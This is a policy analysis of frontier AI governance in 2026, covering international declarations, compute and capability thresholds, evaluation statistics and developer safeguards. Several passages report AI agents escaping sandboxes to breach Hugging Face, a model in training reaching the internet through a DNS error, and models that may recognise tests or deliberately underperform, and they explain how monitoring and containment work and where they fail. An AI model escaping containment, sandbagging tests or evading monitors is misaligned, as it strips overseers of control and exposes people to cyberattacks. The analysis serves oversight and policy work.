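The French presidency presented the text as the first declaration to bring together companies' commitments to a coordinated international response. It is new only in that governments and developers signed the same document. Sixteen companies had already signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, including Google and Meta, which BetaKit reports did not sign in Paris. The Seoul companies also promised to stop if no safeguard was adequate, and the commitments the French presidency announced in November include no equivalent.

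Only six governments signed the French statement, and the leaders of all but France had already backed the Call for Control. France could pass laws governing Mistral, and Canada could do the same for Cohere, but OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, and the United States did not sign. China did not sign either. The statement gives no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews, and BetaKit notes that it is unclear how anyone would enforce its promises.

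Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting but did not sign the text at the launch. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, called for countries to exchange more on assessing risks but stressed that they might oversee models differently, which may explain her reluctance to sign a common text. Her British counterpart, Andy Burnham, offered AISI's expertise and spoke of taking the subject to the G20, where Britain was preparing its own proposal. The text remains open for all three to join.

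### The San Francisco Declaration

Six days later, on 15 November, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The partners were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. All of them belong to Pax Silica, a group the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (News, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week.

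The signatories agreed to protect sensitive technology and the critical infrastructure on which AI supply chains rely, such as ports, energy systems and communications networks. In the text reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), sensitive technology includes goods, software, materials and knowledge. A technology counts as sensitive if its theft or illicit transfer to "hostile actors" would give them a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage, according to Tseng's *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (2026), first published by The Epoch Times.

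The weights of a frontier model seem to fit that definition easily. The declaration is therefore relevant to the theft of models, which the Call for Control does not mention. But it defines what to protect, with little on how to protect it. The signatories resolved to set up working groups, and the State Department has proposed five, on innovation policy, the adoption of AI in key sectors, supply chains, security hubs, and security and resilience. The security and resilience group could eventually produce common requirements for guarding weights. For now, the signatories have promised to cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies", so each keeps its own rules.

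The agreement signed in San Francisco aims to keep AI technology away from adversaries. Its signatories did not commit to testing models for dangerous behaviour or to letting outsiders test them. A developer could meet the agreement's aim completely while running tests as badly isolated as OpenAI's were in July.

The declaration also does not obviously address the dependence that US allies discovered in June, when a US order cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), Pax Silica is meant to reduce "coercive dependencies", in which a supplier could use its position to put pressure on other countries. The partners evidently had suppliers outside the group in mind. A British hospital or an Australian security agency that relies on an American model faces a risk from a supplier inside the group,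 and none of the five proposed working groups is clearly meant to address that risk.

The text does not name China, and when the State Department launched Pax Silica, it said the group was not meant to isolate any one country. But Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for the Chinese foreign ministry, said that China opposed drawing ideological lines and forming exclusive groups in AI. China had some reason to feel targeted. On the day of the signing, Tseng reports, the US Commerce Department released a rule meant to stop companies based in China and other "countries of concern" from using advanced American chips in data centres in third countries. The rule is US law, so it is much harder to ignore than the declaration.

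No country signed both the Paris Call and the San Francisco Declaration at their launches. Only Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had backed both the San Francisco Declaration and the Call for Control. So far, the governments that want to restrain developers have mostly been different from those that want to protect the technology. The Netherlands is expected to sign the San Francisco Declaration, which would make it the first country to join all three and would at least show that a government can see their aims as compatible.

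### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Of the three texts, Britain signed only the San Francisco one, but it has the most ambitious plan for the next step. It takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants the group's leaders to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit on 27 and 28 November that year. The G20 consists of 19 large economies, the EU and the African Union, and accounts for 85% of the world's economic output, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026).

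He first set out the idea at the UN on 22 September, when he promised to seek global principles and standards for the secure development of AI. ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026) reports that his model was the response to the 2008 financial crisis. The G20 used small working groups to draw up principles, which each country then put into practice at home.

On 30 November he gave the plan more shape. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails" on which he wants international agreement:

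- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents, so that governments and the public are informed.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept from bad actors.

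The first three could become rules fairly easily, since one can imagine a test for each. The fourth is harder to define, and journalists have summarised it quite differently. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) describes it as a safeguard against misuse, whereas bdnews24's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) describes it as maximising the benefits of AI while managing its risks. A government could accept either version and do very little. The fourth may be there to attract countries that care more about access to AI than about its dangers, which would be a sensible reason to include it.

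Burnham is concerned about how companies develop AI, particularly recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. He was drawing on a letter the AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) had sent him the day before. According to a summary by Inc. Russia (2026), AISI warned that companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. Governments and outside researchers may therefore learn late what the models can do.

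A duty to test a model before deployment may leave the riskiest period uncovered if the company first uses the model internally for half a year, unless the rule counts internal use as deployment. AISI's evidence includes Anthropic's estimate that Claude models did most of the work on 26% of its research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. AISI acknowledges that it doesn't know when or how much development will speed up, and a shortage of computing power or training data could slow it down.

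The AI Security Institute (AISI) is supposed to provide the details in draft standards, to be published for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. It had not published them by 30 November. Inc. Russia describes them as voluntary industry standards covering the monitoring of frontier models, transparency about automated research, and risk management. AISI had already said in October, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements". It hopes to help developers establish good practice, which could later inform formal standards.

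Britain is therefore asking other countries to agree on independent checks that it does not yet require at home. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on developers' goodwill. This weakens Burnham's comparison with 2008. When the G20 agreed on principles for banks, its members already had financial regulators that could demand a bank's records and punish it for breaking the rules. Few countries have regulators with similar powers over frontier AI, so members of a compact modelled on the G20 principles would first need to create those powers.

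Burnham's government is also preparing a binding law, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would require providers of essential services, data centres and managed IT services to report serious attacks within 24 hours or face tougher fines. The bill mainly covers organisations that an AI-assisted attack might hit, rather than the AI developers. The proposed guardrails would have the developers report "quickly", with no deadline or fine.

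The G20's great advantage over the Paris group is that it includes the United States, China and India. Their membership is also the main obstacle, because the G20 works by consensus. President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), and Washington and Beijing are pursuing their own dialogue. The compact is still a proposal, and Burnham is asking other governments to support it. He has said that waiting until November 2027 would be too slow. In the meantime, he has offered other countries AISI's expertise and asked companies to accept its evaluations voluntarily.

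### The five proposals compared

In the table, "open" means that the proposal leaves the matter to later negotiation.

| Proposal | Testing | Incident reporting | Verification | Penalties | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control (September 2026) | Companies test before deployment and admit independent evaluators | Governments share reports of serious incidents | UN members explore an institution that could enable it | None | Neither signed |
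| Guterres's UN framework (requested November 2026) | Open | Open | Open | Open | Both are UN members and could negotiate |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | Common evaluation framework, access for independent experts, public repository of non-sensitive results | Stronger early warning and notification; signatories study a dedicated mechanism | Independent experts evaluate models; no body named to check that signatories comply | None announced; governments to clarify liability | Neither signed; the US treasury secretary took part |
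| San Francisco Declaration (November 2026) | No duty to test models | No duty for developers announced | States cooperate in enforcing their own protections | None of its own; national laws apply | The United States leads; China is outside and objects |
| Manchester Compact (proposed for November 2027) | Independent experts check how developers manage risks; AISI is drafting voluntary standards | Developers report quickly; deadline open | Independent experts; who appoints them is open | None proposed so far | Both are G20 members; neither has agreed to it |

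## Deciding which models are covered: thresholds and tests

None of the five proposals contains a number that a developer could use to check whether the rules apply to its next model. Legislators and companies have used two kinds of threshold. A compute threshold is based on how much computation a developer uses to train a model, which it can estimate before it starts. A capability threshold is based on what the finished model can do, which somebody has to test. Compute is easier to measure, but a model's danger comes from its abilities, and developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same computation.

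### Counting computation

In a "dense" language model, every parameter, or weight, takes part in processing every token. Training a large model of this kind takes roughly

C ≈ 6ND

operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to run the model and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

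6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept this formula. They also let developers estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. By that method, the same training run would occupy 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for about six weeks at half their peak speed.

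Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, unless the developer can show otherwise. This threshold was still in the legal text of 27 July 2026, which the European Commission's *Article 51* page reproduces. The example model exceeds it, so its developer would have to evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it against attack.

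Three US states set the threshold ten times higher. California's law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York adopted California's definition when it amended its own law in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and Illinois uses the same figure. California's law is in force, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. The example model would need more than five times as much training computation to qualify.

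California and New York also limit the heavier duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. That spares small companies, but it would work badly in an international agreement, because a government laboratory may have no revenue.

Proposals for international agreements differ even more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight, four of which set numerical thresholds. The strictest would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, while two would allow it up to 10²⁷. The example would be illegal under two of the four and need a licence or monitoring under the other two. The disagreement is probably more about how dangerous today's models already are than about how to count operations.

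A developer in the EU has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, which can be before training begins. The Commission expects the compute estimate to be accurate to within 30%. The model in the example would still be above the threshold, at about 1.3 × 10²⁵, if the true figure were 30% lower. But a model estimated at 9 × 10²⁴ could be above or below the threshold.

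### What the count misses

Distillation is one way to get a capable model with less computation. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model picks up much of the large one's ability. The Commission asks developers to count the computation they use to generate private training data, but not the computation used to train the large model. New York's original law explicitly covered distilled models, but the amendment removed that clause. A company that distils its own frontier model is still a frontier developer because it trained the larger model, but one that distils another company's model may not be.

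Developers also keep training a model after the main run, for example by letting it attempt problems and rewarding good answers. California and the EU both count this computation when the original developer does the training, but a 6ND estimate based only on the main run's tokens leaves it out. When another company does the training, the EU treats that company as responsible for a new model only if it used more than a third of the original computation, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. In the example, that is 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Someone could use much less computation than that to make the model better at cyberattacks. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that a little additional training can improve performance significantly when it teaches a model to use more computation while it runs.

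That last kind of computation, called inference, is the hardest to fit into a training threshold. A user can let a model reason for longer, or have it try a problem many times and keep the best answer. In a hypothetical example from Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that makes up the difference with inference. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that extra inference eventually stops helping, and that a model of GPT-4's level might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase. However, developers are quickly learning how to make models benefit from more of it. In AISI's simulated cyberattacks, the models' scores were still rising when they reached the token limit.

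There are several suggestions for repairing the threshold:

- *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* floats a second, lower line, for example at 10²⁴ operations, for models whose later training prepares them to use a lot of inference. This would be simple to write into a law. But developers now train many of their models this way, so the lower line could become the only one that matters.
- *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) considers counting all computation in development and use, with cloud companies keeping track. The cloud companies would then have to learn something about what their customers are doing. They would also miss anyone who runs an open-weight model on private machines.
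- *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests adding the logarithms of training and inference computation, each with a weight. Somebody would have to choose the weights, and a developer can't know before release how much computation its users will spend.

Even without these gaps, a fixed threshold becomes outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the EU's threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had asked the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the state's definitions. Under the law, it should prefer definitions that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify.

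Raising the threshold keeps the rules focused on the most advanced models, but it's not obvious that the rules should focus there. A model that can break into a hospital's network is still dangerous after a rival releases a better one. Under the EU's definition, a high-impact model matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the day, and the Commission says this level isn't fixed. A developer whose model has fallen behind could therefore argue that the model no longer qualifies, even if it is as dangerous as before.

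For these reasons, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats compute mainly as a first filter for picking out models that need closer evaluation. Ansari also wants to keep compute for that purpose. The EU's system already works partly like this. If a model is above the compute threshold, its developer can present benchmark results to show that it isn't among the most advanced, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities. A developer can't avoid classification by pointing to its safeguards, which seems right, since the classification decides whether the law requires those safeguards.

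A threshold also has no effect on a model that the law doesn't cover. *Pacing Frontier AI Models* summarizes Huijts as saying that internal research models and testing before release are generally outside the scope of the AI Act. But Ansari cites an analysis by Pistillo that finds the Act does cover systems companies use internally, with narrow exceptions. The disagreement matters because an unreleased research model was responsible for most of the attack on Hugging Face. California's law is clearer. It applies to a company once the company has started training a frontier model, and it requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally.

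### Turning a cyber test into a threshold

Most leading companies have capability thresholds of their own. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve published policies and finds such thresholds in nine. OpenAI's policy has two levels, High and Critical, which it applies to cybersecurity among other areas. A model reaches High when it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and Critical when it creates a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of threat. In cybersecurity, High would roughly fit a model that lets many more people carry out known kinds of attack, and Critical would fit one that enables attacks unlike any defenders have faced.

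If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI has to put strong safeguards in place before release and appropriate security controls in place during development. If it reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI also has to have safeguards against the risk during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

Nobody can directly measure whether a model "significantly increases" a risk. To turn the phrase into a test, the people writing a rule have to settle five things:

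- **Tasks.** The tasks should resemble the harm. AISI's 32-step simulated network is closer to a real attack than a set of exam questions, but it has no defenders.
- **Scaffolding.** This is the software around the model that lets it run commands, keep notes and recover from mistakes. The same model can fail with a poor set-up and succeed with a good one.
- **Attempts.** The rule has to say how often the model may try and how many tokens it may use each time.
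- **Pass mark.** This could be one success, success in half of the attempts, or some number of completed steps.
- **Consequence.** Crossing the line might require stronger protection of the weights, limit access to vetted users or block release.

A hypothetical rule combining these elements would restrict a model to vetted users if it takes over the 32-step network in at least half of 100 attempts, using the best available scaffolding and up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Another laboratory could repeat that test, but not a judgement that a risk has become significant.

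Companies disagree about how far to rely on numbers. METR finds that Magic and xAI emphasise quantitative benchmarks, unlike most of the others, whereas Microsoft says qualitative thresholds give it useful flexibility while the field is young. Microsoft has a point, because models quickly outgrow benchmarks, and a developer can train a model to do well or badly on a known one. But if a threshold is a matter of judgement, the company usually decides whether its model has crossed it.

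The companies also compare their models with different baselines. Meta defines its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario. Read literally, this means a Meta model might not cross the line if a rival already sold one that could do the same. OpenAI defines its High level for biological and chemical weapons relative to the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release makes no difference. A common rule would need a single baseline. A fixed one seems better, since otherwise each company could use the others' releases to justify its own.

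Existing laws leave these choices to developers. California requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. The EU's code of practice asks for measurable risk tiers based mainly on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Like the Seoul commitments, neither specifies the level at which these thresholds or tiers should be set.

### How many attempts are enough

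Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on AISI's 32-step network, and later in 6 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to establish that the success rate doubled. A 95% exact confidence interval gives the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with a result. If the true rate were at the lower end of the interval, a model would do at least this well only 2.5% of the time. If it were at the upper end, the model would do this badly or worse only 2.5% of the time. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and equally difficult.

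| Successes | Observed rate | 95% exact interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 31% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 21% to 40% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50% to 70% |

The intervals for 3 and 6 successes in 10 overlap across most of their width. Intervals can overlap even when two results clearly differ, but a direct comparison (Fisher's exact test) also shows no clear difference here. If both versions were equally able, a gap at least this large would appear about 37% of the time. With 100 attempts each, the same success rates would be strong evidence of a difference.

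Suppose the pass mark were a true success rate of 50%, and proving that a model was above or below it required the whole confidence interval to be on that side. A regulator who had to prove that the model was above the mark would need at least 9 successes in 10 attempts. A developer who had to prove that it was below the mark would need at most 1. With 2 to 8 successes, neither could prove its case, and the outcome would depend entirely on who bears the burden of proof. A rule therefore needs to specify the burden of proof as well as the pass mark.

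More attempts would shrink this zone, but they cost money. At AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, 100 attempts could use 10 billion tokens for one model on one task. It may be sensible for testers to start with ten attempts and continue only if the result is unclear, as long as they set the stopping rule in advance.

A 50% pass mark may also be too lenient for cyberattacks, because an attacker often needs to succeed only once. An attacker with a 7% success rate would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Real defenders might block the intruder before that happens, which is another reason to include them in the test.

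### Who would run the tests

National institutes such as AISI are the obvious candidates to run the tests, since some of them already test frontier models and can work with classified information. Ten of them, counting the EU's AI Office, belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. AISI lists the members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States. China is not a member. The UK coordinates the network, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

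The network has practised testing together. It held exercises in November 2024 and February 2025, and in July 2025 it published the results of a third, this time on AI agents. The UK, Singapore and Japan led the third exercise, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Participants divided the work by subject, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the cybersecurity tests. AISI names participants from nine of the network's ten members. The exception is the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

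The exercise aimed to improve methods for testing agents and work towards common practice, not to decide whether any model was safe. This is useful groundwork because two institutes can't rely on each other's results until they know whether a difference comes from the model or from the way they tested it. Agents make this especially difficult because small changes in their tools can change their behaviour. But the exercise did not produce a common pass mark, and no developer had to change a model because of it.

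The other possibility is private auditors, which Illinois is the first US state to require. From January 2028, large frontier developers there must hire an independent auditor every year, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The auditor must have proven expertise in frontier safety and no financial conflict of interest, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

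However, an Illinois auditor checks whether a developer complies with the part of the law on safety frameworks, and the developer writes its own framework. The auditor doesn't have to measure how well a model can attack a network. A company that set a very high threshold could therefore pass the audit by following its own procedures. To run common tests, auditors would need common thresholds, and someone would have to certify that they could apply them competently. DLA Piper describes a discussion draft in Congress, the "Great American AI Act", under which the federal government would license and oversee independent verification organisations. Virginia has asked officials to study a similar system.

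Auditors would probably work best alongside the public institutes. They could run routine tests for many companies, while the institutes kept the sensitive cyber tests and checked a sample of the auditors' work. An auditor has a reason to be lenient if the developer it audits chooses and pays it. Requiring auditors to hold a licence that a government can withdraw would give some protection against this.

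### Making the results trustworthy

A weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. A tester may use poor scaffolding, allow too few tokens, or test a version that refuses dangerous requests, which reveals little about what a thief could do with the model. Bringing out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and METR finds a commitment to it in only seven of the twelve company policies. The rules should require testers to use a version without refusals, tools at least as good as a skilled attacker would have, and enough tokens that adding more no longer improves the results. Testers should repeat the work when better tools appear. If they can't afford enough tokens, they could leave a safety margin by lowering the score at which a model counts as dangerous.

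A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual or deliberately do badly. Either could make the result misleading. METR lists deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's goals while people are watching, among the threats that some companies evaluate. In July, OpenAI's agents showed some awareness of being tested when they reasoned about how the test would score them. They were trying to pass, so this doesn't show that they would have hidden an ability.

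Testers can keep their tasks secret, make them look like ordinary work and compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use. They can also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers for signs that it is treating the task as a test. Ansari includes this check among twenty ways to govern models while they run, but a second expert who rated a sample of the twenty judged it one step less ready for use than Ansari did. The check also works only if the written reasoning reflects what drives the model's behaviour, so it is better as a warning sign than as proof that a result is sound.

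Institutes running the same test can also get different results if their access differs. A developer can give one institute early access to a model without its usual safeguards and offer another only the public version, and the second might wrongly conclude that the model is harmless. AISI depends on developers' goodwill for access, and smaller countries have less to offer in return. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for third-party evaluators in September (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*), but evaluators invited by a company can examine only what it agrees to show them.

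A legal minimum would be more dependable. Illinois will require developers to give auditors access to all the materials they need. An international rule could entitle every qualified evaluator to a version of the model without refusals, enough computing time, the developer's own test results, and enough notice to finish testing before release. According to Ansari, countries can build shared certification and mutual recognition only together. With both in place, a result from one certified institute would count in all participating states, so not every country would have to repeat the tests. That would help countries with no power over the developers, but it would not yet help anyone test an unreleased Chinese model, because China is outside the network and its developers would have to volunteer.

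## Safeguards in development and release

A common rule would probably require the developer of a covered model to isolate the systems used to train and test it, limit the tools and networks it can reach, monitor what it does, protect its weights, restrict dangerous uses, and be able to shut it down. Each measure fails in some circumstances, so developers have to combine them. OpenAI has described many of its own measures since its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but most of the figures on how well those measures work come from the company.

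### Isolation and limited access

Developers usually test an AI agent in a sandbox, a closed software environment where it can run commands without affecting anything outside. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 18 November 2026) describes three barriers around the company's research models. Sandboxes restrict what a model may do. Virtual machines, which imitate separate computers, keep its work away from the physical machine. Network perimeters cut the whole computing cluster off from the internet. OpenAI now thinks developers should train frontier models with no live internet access.

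The company also has teams of its strongest models attack these barriers by trying to reach the internet, escape their sandboxes and contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. A common rule could usefully require such tests, because a sandbox that contained last year's model may not contain the next one, and a fixed checklist wouldn't reveal that. If the models fail to get through a barrier, however, that doesn't prove it is secure.

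One configuration mistake can undo the isolation. In September, a model in training reached the live internet by exploiting an error in OpenAI's DNS settings, which control how computers look up internet addresses. This happened two months after the attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI had strong reason to be careful. Business Today describes the case in *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

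Isolation is more practical during research than once a model is in use. People buy agents to work with their files, websites and email, so banning internet access would make most of these products useless. OpenAI therefore relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring during research, when it can't yet trust a model's behaviour. Once employees or customers use the model, the company relies more on the model's training and on limited permissions. It requires a safety review before each new stage. The move from research to internal use may be the most important one for an international rule to cover, since AISI has warned that companies use their strongest models internally for months before release.

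These safeguards delay work and require more computation. After OpenAI determined that Astra, its most capable model family, might have a critical level of cyber capability, it required its strictest security for all work on Astra and on cyber models. It kept a significant number of those workloads paused until they met the new standard. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computation during development at 20%. A company that adopts such safeguards alone may lose ground to competitors that don't, which is a fairly good argument for requiring them of every company.

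### Monitoring

Monitoring can catch problems that isolation misses. According to Business Today, OpenAI's system first uses probes to check a model's internal activity for suspicious patterns. Other models then review the model's reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full record to decide whether a person should step in. The system covers evaluations, internal use of the coding agent Codex, and all frontier reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

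When OpenAI replayed the records of the July attack through the new system, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the replay was an easy test because the engineers already knew what the July agents had done. The September escape is better evidence because nobody had staged it. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a human responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Still, it is a single case, and a company can't count the incidents its monitors miss.

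An alert is also useless if staff ignore it, as OpenAI's staff did in June, so a rule would need to give someone on call the authority to stop a training run.

Monitoring gets harder if a model doesn't reveal what it is doing. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability" for how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is easier to catch than one that doesn't. If training made models more capable but less monitorable, a developer could miss more mistakes and unsafe behaviour even with all its monitors running.

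Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI can surpass human abilities. Whether developers could build stronger systems would first depend on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Altman and Brockman suggested setting common benchmarks using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity could help show how advanced a model is, but other tests would have to show whether people can still monitor it. The two also cited the competitive disadvantage of OpenAI's pause in September as a reason for common standards.

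Developers could put their evidence on containment and monitoring into a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable, as operators do in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It treats a full safety case as an aspiration, because each new level of capability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted. A regulator could challenge such a document but would still depend on the developer's account of its own systems.

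### Protecting the weights

Weight security is meant to prevent the theft of a model, whereas isolation is meant to contain it. The strongest protection is slow and expensive, so requiring it for every model makes little sense. A graded scheme would require more protection for models whose theft could do more harm, and could define each level by the attacker it should stop. The lowest level might stop an opportunistic hacker, a middle level a criminal group or a dishonest employee, and the highest a foreign intelligence service.

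*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, examines how seven US compliance regimes enforce security requirements in other industries, including nuclear, chemicals and health care. It also draws on interviews with experts from government, industry and cybersecurity. It finds that a regime needs a capable body to lead it, clear security requirements, and ways to verify and enforce compliance. Where one of these was weak, fewer firms complied and security gaps were more frequent.

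They also found that good regimes adjust their demands to each firm's level of risk and ability to comply, and involve the firms in the design. Graded security levels fit the first of these principles. Mitch and colleagues then compared four ways of applying the lessons to AI:

| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | High |
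| Authorisation to sell to the US federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and they concern American institutions. Congress could create the strongest regime for OpenAI and Anthropic, but no international body has comparable power over them. Authorisation for government use might work better internationally. Several countries could refuse to buy from any developer that didn't meet a shared security level, and their combined purchases might be large enough to give developers a reason to comply, though this would have little effect on a company that sells nothing to them.

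Weight security also fails if someone can copy a model's abilities without copying the model. In adversarial distillation, an outsider trains a new model on a frontier model's outputs without permission, and the new model can pick up cyber skills without the safeguards that governed their use. The reasoning a model generates before answering is especially useful for this, so developers often hide it. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an internal test in which simulated attackers recovered hidden reasoning from GPT-6 Astra in 54% of attempts on average, but in only 0.2% from the later GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards. The test covered only hidden reasoning, and an outsider could still train a model on the answers that every customer sees.

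### Filtering requests

A developer that serves a model from its own computers can check what people ask it to do. Many use classifiers, separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests or replies. When Anthropic restored worldwide access to Claude Fable 5 after the US order in June, it published a list of the cyber harms that the model's classifiers were and were not designed to prevent. Other developers would need to write similar lists before anyone could agree on what a common filter should block.

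The difficulty is that defenders and attackers ask for many of the same things. Someone who wants to find a flaw in a program may intend to fix it or to exploit it. Since most users are honest, even an accurate filter will mostly block honest people. Suppose users send 100,000 cyber requests, of which 0.5% are malicious, and a filter catches 95% of the malicious requests but also wrongly blocks 1% of the legitimate ones. The figures are illustrative:

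| | Malicious | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |
| Blocked | 475 | 995 | 1,470 |
| Let through | 25 | 98,505 | 98,530 |

About two thirds of the blocked requests (995 of 1,470) are legitimate. To bring that share below half, the developer would have to cut the rate of wrongful blocks from 1% to under 0.48%. Doing so by making the filter more lenient would probably let more malicious requests through. A rule requiring developers to catch 95% of malicious requests could therefore look strict but mainly inconvenience defenders, unless it also limited wrongful blocks.

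Developers can reduce the problem by identifying some honest users in advance. Suppose 80% of legitimate requests came from approved defenders and bypassed the filter. The filter would then wrongly block only 199 requests, and about 70% of those it stopped would be malicious. But if 50 of the 500 malicious requests also came from approved accounts, perhaps because someone had stolen a password, about 70 malicious requests would get through instead of 25. The benefit therefore depends on how well the developer chooses and supervises its approved users.

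### Trusted access for defenders

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026) explains that individuals can verify their identity on a website, while businesses apply through an OpenAI representative. Approved users get models that are less likely to refuse requests involving security education, defensive programming or responsible vulnerability research. Users who also show that they are professional defenders can apply for higher tiers. In April, users in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, which could examine compiled software without the source code.

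OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. By August, it had added "Blue" and "Red" tiers to a related project, Daybreak, and a newer model for approved users, GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

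An identity check doesn't show what a user will do, so OpenAI may restrict its more permissive models where it can't see how people use them, for example when a customer has arranged for OpenAI to keep no data. This is a sensible way to prevent misuse, but it is awkward for a bank or a foreign security agency, which might have good reasons not to show an American company its unfixed flaws.

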